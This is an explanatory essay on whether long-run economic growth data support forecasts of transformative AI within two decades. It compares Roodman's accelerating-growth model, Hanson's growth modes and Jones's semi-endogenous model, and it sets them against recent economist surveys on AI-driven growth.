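# Forecasting transformative AI within two decades: the case from AI itself and the evidence of long-run economic growth

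## The question and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers expect it in the 2030s or 2040s because of trends in AI itself. Computing power keeps growing, and each generation of models handles longer and harder tasks than the last. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on such forecasts since 2018, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experts who had moved to later dates and then, within months, began moving back. Because opinion can shift this quickly, a forecaster may want a check that does not depend on the latest models, such as the long record of economic growth.

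The result of the check depends on how far back one looks. Frontier income, meaning output per person in the technologically leading countries, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, identifies the Great Depression as the only real interruption in the American series. Electric power, television and the computer all spread during those 150 years without raising the rate. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that the trend rate at the frontier has never exceeded 3% a year. Anyone who extends this trend to 2040 expects no second industrial revolution and growth of roughly 2%.

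Over ten thousand years the picture is very different. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took some 6,400 years and the next about 500. Anyone who extends this pattern expects growth of 30% a year before long, which is the kind of upheaval that the AI forecasters have in mind. (Taken literally, the shrinking intervals would have brought 30% growth by about 1950. Two intervals are not much to go on.)

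### What the two records measure

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It also equals population multiplied by average income, because whatever people spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income. This second definition makes it possible to estimate GWP for prehistory. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) begins its series in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. That gives a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so before then the series is largely an estimate of population.

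Economists commonly split growth in gross world product (GWP) into growth of frontier income, population growth, and catch-up growth, which occurs when poorer countries narrow the gap with the leading countries. GWP can therefore rise by 3% a year while frontier income rises by 2%.

The two records conflict more because they cover different periods than because they measure different things. The measure matters somewhat, since population growth drove most of the ancient acceleration and has fallen by half since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968. But Davidson finds that growth in income per person also sped up over the long run in the United States, England and France, and that frontier growth became roughly constant only from about 1900.

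### Steady, accelerating and explosive growth

In economics, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. An economy that grows by 0.03% every year is growing exponentially, even though it grows very slowly and "exponential" means fast in everyday speech. Under super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. On a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a tenfold increase, exponential growth is a straight line and super-exponential growth bends upwards.

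A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The table applies this formula to the three rates in the historical record and to a further tenfold increase. The dates in the last column come from Roodman's series.

| Annual growth | Time to double | Change over ten years | When GWP first grew this fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | +0.3% | around 5000 BCE |
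| 0.3% | about 230 years | +3% | around 1400 |
| 3% | about 23 years | +34% | shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | about 14 times larger | never so far |

Davidson calls the last row, growth in GWP of more than 30% a year, explosive growth. His plain-language companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates this rate with past changes sped up tenfold. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years at the faster rate. Davidson adds that such growth need not be good for anyone, since its effects on human welfare are a separate matter.

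### Two definitions of transformative AI

The comparison with the industrial revolution goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky (2016) wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. He meant a very large change, but Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers imagined a smaller one, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

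Even so, the comparison is imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale. Forecasters have defined the idea more precisely in two ways, by economic growth and by what AI systems can do.

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster than now, which means 20–30% a year. She reasons by analogy with the industrial revolution, when world growth rose roughly tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The definition doesn't specify what the software does or how it works. When the interviewer in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) worried that this made transformative AI hard to picture, Cotra replied that the definition isolates what she and her colleagues care about. In practice,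 she said, they often imagine one deep-learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, that automates enough tasks to speed up growth by that much.

Capability definitions specify the tasks that AI must be able to do. One condition in Karnofsky's longer 2016 definition is AI that can do the work of most full-time jobs, or of jobs that account for more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which unaided machines must do every economically valuable task better than people and would thereby automate all human labour "if implemented".

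Those last two words mark the difference that matters for reading economic history. On the growth definition, anyone who expects transformative AI by 2045 expects world growth of 20% or more at about that time, while anyone who extends the modern trend expects about 3%. These forecasts contradict each other, with one small exception: Cotra assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, and a government could forbid that.

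If transformative AI is defined by its capabilities, both forecasts can come true. The machines might exist in 2035 while the world economy still grows by 3% in 2040, because firms have been slow to reorganise or because a few tasks that only people can do slow down the rest. Predicting the growth rate from the capability requires an economic argument. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) provides one by reviewing models in which full automation of production raises the growth rate dramatically. A person could reject that conclusion about the economy while accepting every claim about the machines.

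*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study whose prose was largely drafted by language models under human direction, separates three events that forecasters tend to merge: when a capability first exists, when widely used products include it, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The lag for AI may well be shorter, because software spreads faster than wiring. Still, an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

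The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Cotra describes something similar on a conference panel in New York, where seven or eight of about ten panellists thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she pressed some of them, they retreated to a much milder idea of the technology.

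AI could also transform the world while adding little to output, and so meet one definition but not the other. Karnofsky's 2016 list includes surveillance and autonomous weapons powerful enough to drive a transition of the same magnitude. A forecast of steady growth would not be an argument against AI of that sort.

### Why Open Philanthropy studied economic growth

Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and how much it should spend depends partly on when such AI will arrive. In a 2020 draft report for the organisation, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI, in the growth sense, at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson remarks that these are high probabilities for what looks like an extraordinary claim. He thought economics might overturn them if it gave strong reasons to expect world growth of about 3% a year until 2100, because such reasons would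 rule out explosive growth and therefore transformative AI in Cotra's sense. Prompted by Karnofsky, he examined whether such reasons exist in a study published in 2021.

Roodman's study of the previous year was broader. He wanted to know whether the mathematical shape of past growth is informative about the future, and AI was only one of the prospects that made the question interesting. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky later used both studies to set the burden of proof, meaning how good an argument for transformative AI this century has to be before a sensible person takes it seriously.

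In this test, a convincing economic case for 3% growth would have refuted Cotra's dates, but the lack of one adds little support for them, so they still depend on the evidence she already had. The test was also in-house, since the same organisation employed Cotra, Davidson and Roodman. Karnofsky discloses this, and Davidson invited reviews of his drafts and directed readers to the reviews.

### Starting points and the weight of evidence

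The idea of a burden of proof relies on a distinction from the study of forecasting between the outside view, which is a forecast based on statistics about similar cases, and the inside view, which is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand. One of Karnofsky's examples is a founder who says that her startup will be the next Google. There are perhaps millions of startups and hardly any become Google, so on the outside view her initial probability of success is very low. Her product, team and early sales are evidence for the inside view, and they have to be remarkable to raise that probability much.

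The outside view is hard to apply to world growth because people disagree about which past cases are similar. Cotra, in her interview with 80,000 Hours, traces much of the dispute over AI's economic effects to this disagreement. She says both camps start from a simple outside view, but one uses the last 150 years at the frontier and the other uses ten thousand years of acceleration. Neither record is about AI, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she describes fitting a curve to past growth as a very simple method and "not very AI-centric".

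Whatever estimate a forecaster starts with, new evidence should move it by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbours are away, and then notices that their curtains are closed at noon. The neighbours leave them closed on 80% of days when they are away and 20% of days when they are at home, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the neighbours closed their curtains equally often in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and her estimate would not change. Similarly, ordinary growth this year is evidence against transformative AI in ten years' time only to the extent that ordinary growth would be less likely if transformative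 AI were that close.

Forecasters who consider economic history when predicting AI choose among three starting points. The long-acceleration view extends a ten-thousand-year trend of rising growth rates, as Roodman did with a model whose median date for a growth explosion is 2047. On the steady-growth view, the roughly constant growth of the last 150 years will continue or gradually slow. The independent case bases a date on facts about AI rather than the history of output, as Cotra did by estimating how much computing power a transformative system would need.

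## The view that ten thousand years of accelerating growth point to an explosion this century

The best-known early forecast of this kind was of population rather than economic output. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Population had grown faster as it got larger, and the fitted curve reached infinity in late 2026.

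They attributed this pattern to communication. In most animal species, crowding increases competition for food, and the population levels off. People can also cooperate and copy one another's inventions, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive and may grow faster.

On a curve of this shape, each doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. In 1960, with 66 years left, population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by von Foerster's mathematics, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

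The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, adds that von Foerster never expected doomsday to happen, because he thought social or ecological limits would hold population down first.

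The curve predicted world population well for about thirty years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and in 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Actual population fell below the curve around 1993. The formula gives more than 25 billion people for 2020, whereas the United Nations' estimate for 2024, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), is about 8.2 billion. Birth rates have fallen by more than half since 1960. The UN now expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, as Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports.

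The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, about 25 years before total population fell below the curve. A forecaster who looked only at total population would have kept trusting the formula long after growth had stopped accelerating.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the idea an economic basis in 1993. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), Kremer assembled a population series going back a million years and usually assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence. Under that assumption, better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones, and more people have more ideas. Kremer estimated that the population growth rate had risen somewhat more than in proportion to population. His data ended in 1960, just before the growth rate began to fall.

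Roodman's paper is the fullest statement of the long-acceleration view. He studied gross world product (GWP) instead of population because he thinks output is a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate, and because output growth has slowed less than population growth since the 1960s. He posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but the text dates from June 2020 and the data end in 2019.

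### The growth equation

The model says that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If *y* is GWP and *g* is its growth rate, then

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where ^ means "to the power of", *s* is a positive constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, which is almost exactly the curve that von Foerster fitted to population.

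For any *B* above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date. The growth rate is the yearly increase in output divided by output, so the equation can also be written as

d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*^(1 + *B*)

The easiest way to solve it is to follow the quantity *y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule, its rate of change is −*B* × *y*^(−*B* − 1) × d*y*/d*t*. Substituting the equation for d*y*/d*t* cancels every power of *y* and leaves −*sB*, a constant. The quantity therefore falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero. Since *y*^(−*B*) can be zero only if *y* is infinite, output becomes infinite on that date. If the date is *T*, the solution is

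*y* = [*sB*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*)

and the time left at any moment is 1/(*B* × *g*) years. Exponential growth escapes this fate because *y*^0 is always 1 and never shrinks.

Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, output must rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, for the growth rate to double. One standard error either way gives factors between 3.2 and 4. The table shows an economy that starts at 3% growth and grows exactly as the equation predicts.

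| Growth rate per year | Output compared with the start | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 61 |
| 6% | 3.5 | 30 |
| 12% | 12 | 15 |
| 24% | 44 | 8 |
| 48% | 155 | 4 |

Growth takes half of the remaining time to rise from 3% to 6%, a change that could be mistaken for a long boom. When it reaches 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, output is about 66 times its starting level and six years are left.

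### Why growth might rise with output

Without a reason for larger economies to grow faster, the equation would only be a curve fitted to data. Roodman's reason is that ideas can be shared. Two farmers cannot plough the same field at once, but any number can use the same method of ploughing, so one discovery can raise productivity everywhere.

He illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Suppose that over a generation people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills creates a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling the technology doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36, compared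 with a fourfold rise in the previous generation.

The example assumes that output is turned into more of every input, including people, and falling birth rates have called that assumption into question. If it holds, though, growth normally accelerates. Roodman examined a family of standard growth models in which output feeds back into all inputs, and found that they tend either to decay or to explode and essentially never grow at a steady positive rate. Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, which economics students still learn, settles at a constant growth rate, but only because Solow assumed that labour and technology grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model.

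The best argument for the long-acceleration view is probably that the equation behind its infinite forecast is a special case of ordinary growth theory, even though such a forecast looks mathematically naive. Roodman thinks the constant growth at the frontier over the last two centuries is harder to explain than the acceleration before it.

### Adding the accidents of history

A smooth curve doesn't account for random events such as the Black Death. Such events also have longer-lasting effects in this model than they would under exponential growth. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its growth, which delays every later advance. Similarly, if someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, the economy becomes larger and makes its next discoveries sooner.

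Kremer's statistical method did not fully account for how random shocks compound between observations. It attached one random error to the average growth rate between each pair of observations. But in a long interval, an early shock changes growth for the rest of the interval, so the range of possible outcomes becomes wide and lopsided, with a few ending far above the rest. Interval length matters a great deal because the earliest two observations in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart and the latest two are nine years apart.

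Roodman therefore added small, continuous shocks that affect all later growth. The mathematics comes from finance, where economists use it to price options on shares whose value fluctuates constantly. For any starting level of GWP, the model gives a probability distribution for GWP at every later date. It has four parameters: *s*, *B*, the size of the shocks, and a constant rate at which productive capacity decays or improves by itself.

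Roodman fitted the model by calculating how likely each observation was given the one before, and choosing the parameter values that made the whole series most likely. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain. His preferred series begins in 10,000 BCE and includes only one observation per decade after 1950, since short-term ups and downs might otherwise hide the long-run trend.

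The fitted model can generate alternative histories from the same starting point. Among twenty that Roodman plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories. A statistical test also firmly rejects constant exponential growth as a description of the whole period.

Starting from gross world product in 2019, Roodman's model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that the economy never explodes, though he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Growth becomes explosive slightly earlier, and Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% probability of annual growth of at least 30% by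 2043.

These probabilities all account for chance historical events and imprecise estimates, but they assume that growth follows the equation. The figure of 1 in 10^69 is therefore almost no guide to how confident anyone should be.

Roodman tested how changes to the data affect the median explosion date. Lowering all the GWP figures to reflect their uncertainty, which affects the ancient ones most, moves the date to 2050, and raising them moves it to 2043. The choice of observations matters more. Using annual data after 1950 gives 2073, and starting a million years ago gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the recent data are by decade or by year. Applying the model to population alone gives 2175, nearly 150 years after von Foerster's date.

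Other researchers have fitted similar curves and arrived at different dates. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) found that population and economic output were both consistent with reaching infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. The date is close to Roodman's, but this is weak corroboration because everyone in the field relies on much the same few estimates of the distant past.

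### Where the fit fails

Roodman also tested the model's predictions for each date from 1600 onwards. He fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward, and noted the actual figure's percentile among them. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high one would be no more likely after another high one than after a low one.

The model's errors are clustered in time. Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then taken in the early growth of the industrial revolution. All four values since 1990 are low relative to the model's predictions. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier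 history would suggest. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind the long-run trend.

In Roodman's series, world output was six times larger in 2015 than in 1965. With *B* at 0.55, that increase should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.7. Instead, the growth rate fell from 5.0% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019.

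The same problem affects the date of 2047. Putting Roodman's estimates into the growth equation gives a growth rate of about 7% for 2019, but the actual rate was 2.9%. If the equation started from the actual rate and kept the same *B*, it would reach infinity about 60 years later, in the early 2080s. The median of 2047 therefore depends on the economy quickly returning to a path it left decades ago.

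The predicted date also moved later when more recent data were added. When Roodman ended his data in 2000, for a comparison with another series, the median date for the explosion was 2031. With data through 2019, it was 2047, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

Defenders of the view can reply that growth has stalled before. In Roodman's series, GWP did not grow between 200 and 500 CE and shrank between 1300 and 1400, yet the acceleration resumed both times. He says the present slowdown might be a pause of a century or so, and that nobody can be sure. The comparison is imperfect because the economy was not getting larger during the earlier stalls, so the equation did not predict faster growth. Since the 1960s the economy has become much larger and growth has slowed anyway, which is direct evidence against the link between size and growth,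 at least in its recent form.

### History as a series of growth modes

The enormous long-run rise in growth need not have followed a smooth curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposed that history consists of a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. He calls these periods growth modes and fits them to estimates of world output over two million years.

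In his preferred version, output is a combination of three exponentials, and the fit determines how abruptly each gives way to the next. The table gives his results. He includes the growth of the largest animal brains as a reference point for the time before humans, although brain size is not a measure of output.

| Growth mode | Time to double | Start of dominance | Speed compared with the previous mode |
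|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

Farming replaced hunting abruptly, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry has taken over from farming gradually, and Hanson suggests that they helped each other, as better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better farm equipment. Because of this long overlap, his model has industry becoming dominant only in 2020.

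He suggests that faster modes did not appear earlier because a new way of growing may require an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. A new mode could then exist on a small scale long before it affects total output. One possible early sign of industry is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double.

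Hanson projects the next mode by assuming that it will speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes did. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In an illustration where the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, the economy grows by a larger factor in the following six years than in the previous two million.

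The timing is much less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the brain mode instead gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson's simpler model, which adds up four exponentials, allows a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the transition to industry about forty years too late. He infers that the method is better at estimating how fast a growth mode grows than when it begins.

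Both models also fit the full series more closely than a smooth curve of von Foerster's type that reached infinity in 2004. Their average errors were less than 2%, compared with 10% for the curve. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the two models, because they have more adjustable parameters. The projection also extrapolates from only two transitions between economic modes, or three if one counts the evolution of brains.

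Growth since 2000 has not supported the preferred model. In 2004, Hanson wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the economy was doubling about every 15 years and slowly approaching its true industrial doubling time of about six years, which means growth of about 12% a year. But by Roodman's figures, GWP's doubling time has lengthened since 1950, from 15 years to about 18 and then about 20.

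The simpler model, in which the industrial economy has already settled at its own growth rate, fits this period better. In that model, the growth rate stays constant within a mode until the next one begins, so a long stretch of steady growth is unremarkable, whereas every decade of it is evidence against a smoothly accelerating curve. The model's drawback is that recent growth gives hardly any clue to when the next mode will begin.

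Hanson became more cautious during 2000. In his May text, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change is likely within a century. In the December abstract, he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" a faster mode.

### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He takes an infinite result as a sign that the model has been applied outside the conditions in which it works, where something it leaves out begins to matter. He discusses three omissions.

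In the equation, every discovery spreads instantly around the world, but real innovations take time to adopt. These delays would prevent infinite output, though the economy could still become enormous.

The model also holds fixed the shares of output that people invest, however drastically the world changes. People would presumably respond to such changes, and might anticipate some of them.

Production also depends on nature, which supplies a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When Roodman added slowly renewing natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy accelerated as before and then collapsed as its resources ran out. He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, but it shows that a model can reproduce the past acceleration without predicting endless growth. The absurdity of infinite output is therefore not enough reason to reject every model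 of this type.

Roodman therefore emphasizes the instability of growth rather than the 2047 date. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some kind and thinks AI is its most plausible cause. But the same feedback that speeds up growth could also magnify a disaster, and GWP might soar, plunge, or do one and then the other. He thinks forecasts in which growth simply settles at a modest rate underestimate how unstable the world economy has been, and that the range of credible futures is wide.

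## The view that steady modern growth makes an explosion improbable

The main evidence for steady growth is the 150-year record of frontier income. By Davidson's figures, income in the United States has risen by about 1.8% a year over that period. National statistics cover much of it, whereas the figures for ancient economies are rough estimates. The recent economy of factories, laboratories and small families also probably resembles the economy of 2040 more than an economy of subsistence farmers does.

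The forecast depends heavily on how far one trusts the older figures. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to data with later and later start dates. The model still gave better than even odds of explosive growth by 2100 with data from 1300 onwards, but not with data from 1600 onwards.

Davidson counts people as holding the steady-growth view even if they expect growth to fade by 2100 or rise to about 4% a year, rather than stay at exactly 2%. They all believe that 30% is out of reach, and no large economy has come close to it. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, which doubled its output every seven to eight years. It managed this partly by adopting technologies that richer countries had already invented, which the leading countries can't do.

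### Why growth may slow as ideas get harder to find

A long trend is more convincing if there is a reason for it to continue. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, yet income growth has not sped up. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that ideas get harder to find, so it takes more and more researchers to keep technology improving at the same percentage rate. Economists call his model semi-endogenous because it explains growth as the result of research but usually takes population growth as given. Growth can continue only if the number of researchers keeps rising, which depends on population growth.

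If *A* is the level of technology and *R* is the number of researchers, then technology improves each year by

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

where *δ* is a positive constant. The exponent *λ* is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. Better tools make research easier and raise *φ*, while using up the easy discoveries lowers it.

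Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

*g*_A = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^(1 − *φ*)

Jones assumes that *φ* is less than 1, so the bottom of the fraction gets larger as technology advances. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower percentage growth. For growth to stay constant, the top and bottom must grow at the same rate, which requires *λ* × *g*_R = (1 − *φ*) × *g*_A, where *g*_R is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Rearranging gives the steady-state result:

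*g*_A = [*λ* / (1 − *φ*)] × *g*_R

Technology grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers, not to the number itself, so doubling the number once would speed up growth only temporarily. In the simplest version of the model, income per person grows at the same rate as technology.

Suppose that 4% more researchers each year produce 2% growth. The fraction in square brackets is then 0.5, so 1% more researchers each year would eventually produce only 0.5% growth. If *λ* is 1 and *φ* is −1, which gives that fraction, growth would fall gradually from 2% to about 1.2% after 25 years, 0.9% after 50 and 0.7% after a century.

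The number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, because population growth is falling and the share of people who work in research cannot rise forever. Davidson cites an estimate by Fernald and Jones that the rising share of researchers accounts for 58% of American growth since 1950, and better education, which also has limits, for another 20%. Kruse-Andersen uses a semi-endogenous model to project that income per person will grow by an average of just 0.45% a year until 2100, even without allowing for slower population growth.

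The model has some trouble explaining why income growth held up in the twentieth century while population growth slowed. The growing share of people in research could explain this, as could the opening of skilled jobs to women and people of colour. But so many influences were changing at once that it is hard to distinguish this model from its rivals using the data.

One rival explanation assumes that *φ* is exactly 1, so that a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. But then growth should have accelerated as the number of researchers rose. There is also no obvious reason why better tools and scarcer discoveries should balance exactly. Using 80 years of American data, Bloom and colleagues estimated *φ* at −2.1. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the modern era. He gives a roughly 25% chance that incomes at the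 frontier will keep growing by 2% a year until 2100 even if population growth slows.

On this view, the most likely alternative to an explosion is a gradual slowdown in growth. However, the forecast assumes that researchers are human, and the same model produces a very different result if machines can replace them.

### The argument that growth has already peaked

World economic growth has slowed since the 1960s while the economy has become much larger, so some people conclude that the growth rate has already peaked.

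A reader makes this argument in a comment on *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The commenter says world growth was about 6% in 1965 and about 3.5% after output had doubled three more times. Before then, according to the commenter, growth had always been faster after three doublings, apart from brief fluctuations. Roodman's decade averages show a smaller fall.

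Christiano measures growth by how long output takes to double. In the estimates he uses, the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that had already lasted more than 20 when he wrote. He still expects growth to accelerate again, and thinks the economy will be doubling every few years within roughly 20 to 80 years. He argues that extending 40 years of slowing growth indefinitely is also speculative, and seems like common sense mainly because we have lived through the slowdown.

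The slowdown is nonetheless unusual. By Davidson's figures, the economy grew by a factor of only 1.7 during the slow period from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, but by a factor of 5.4 between 1970 and 2020. In the leading countries, output has increased roughly 10 to 15 times since about 1900 without growth accelerating, which is unlikely to be due to a run of bad luck.

Slower population growth is a better explanation, and by Roodman's figures it accounts for more than half of the decline in world growth. This makes the peak weaker as separate evidence, because Jones's model already predicts slower growth when population growth falls. It also means growth could rise above its 1960s peak if something other than population began to drive it.

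### What economists forecast

Economists who make forecasts to 2100 mostly extend the modern trend. Davidson found that their models typically use data from after 1900 and assume that technology in the leading countries will improve at a constant rate. Some statistical models assume instead that growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run average. In two of these that he examined, explosive growth would be more than 25 standard deviations from the central forecast. That figure is only valid if the model is right, as is the near-certainty of an explosion in Roodman's model.

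Surveys at least let economists consider events that their models leave out. The most systematic survey Davidson found was Christensen's from 2018. The experts' mean forecast was that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth would be below 5%.

Davidson gives three reasons for caution. Few of the experts specialised in forecasts this long, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. They saw twentieth-century growth data, but nothing about the longer acceleration or how AI might restart it. No one asked them about explosive growth or other outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. An average over the whole period can also hide a late burst of growth. If incomes grew by 2% a year for 75 years and then by 30% a year for five, the average would be only about 3.6%.

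A newer survey addresses some of these weaknesses. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts for the American economy, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The project involved the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The 69 economists who took part mostly worked on AI or on growth and technology. Respondents spent about eight hours on the survey on average.

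They also considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a human worker, although businesses may not yet have adopted it widely. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows median forecasts for annual growth in total American output, including growth from a larger population.

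| Group | Overall forecast, 2045–2049 | Forecast if AI progress is rapid, 2045–2049 | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Forecasters with a record of high accuracy | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists expect faster growth than the 1.3% and 1.6% in the two official-style forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for the same period. But their figure for rapid progress is lower than the average American growth of about 4.1% between 1951 and 1973. Their most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

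The AI in the rapid scenario comes close to meeting some researchers' capability-based definitions of transformative AI. Most of these economists evidently doubt that such AI would raise growth to 20–30%, which is what Cotra means by transformative. They could be wrong, but the usual complaint that economists haven't considered powerful AI doesn't apply to them.

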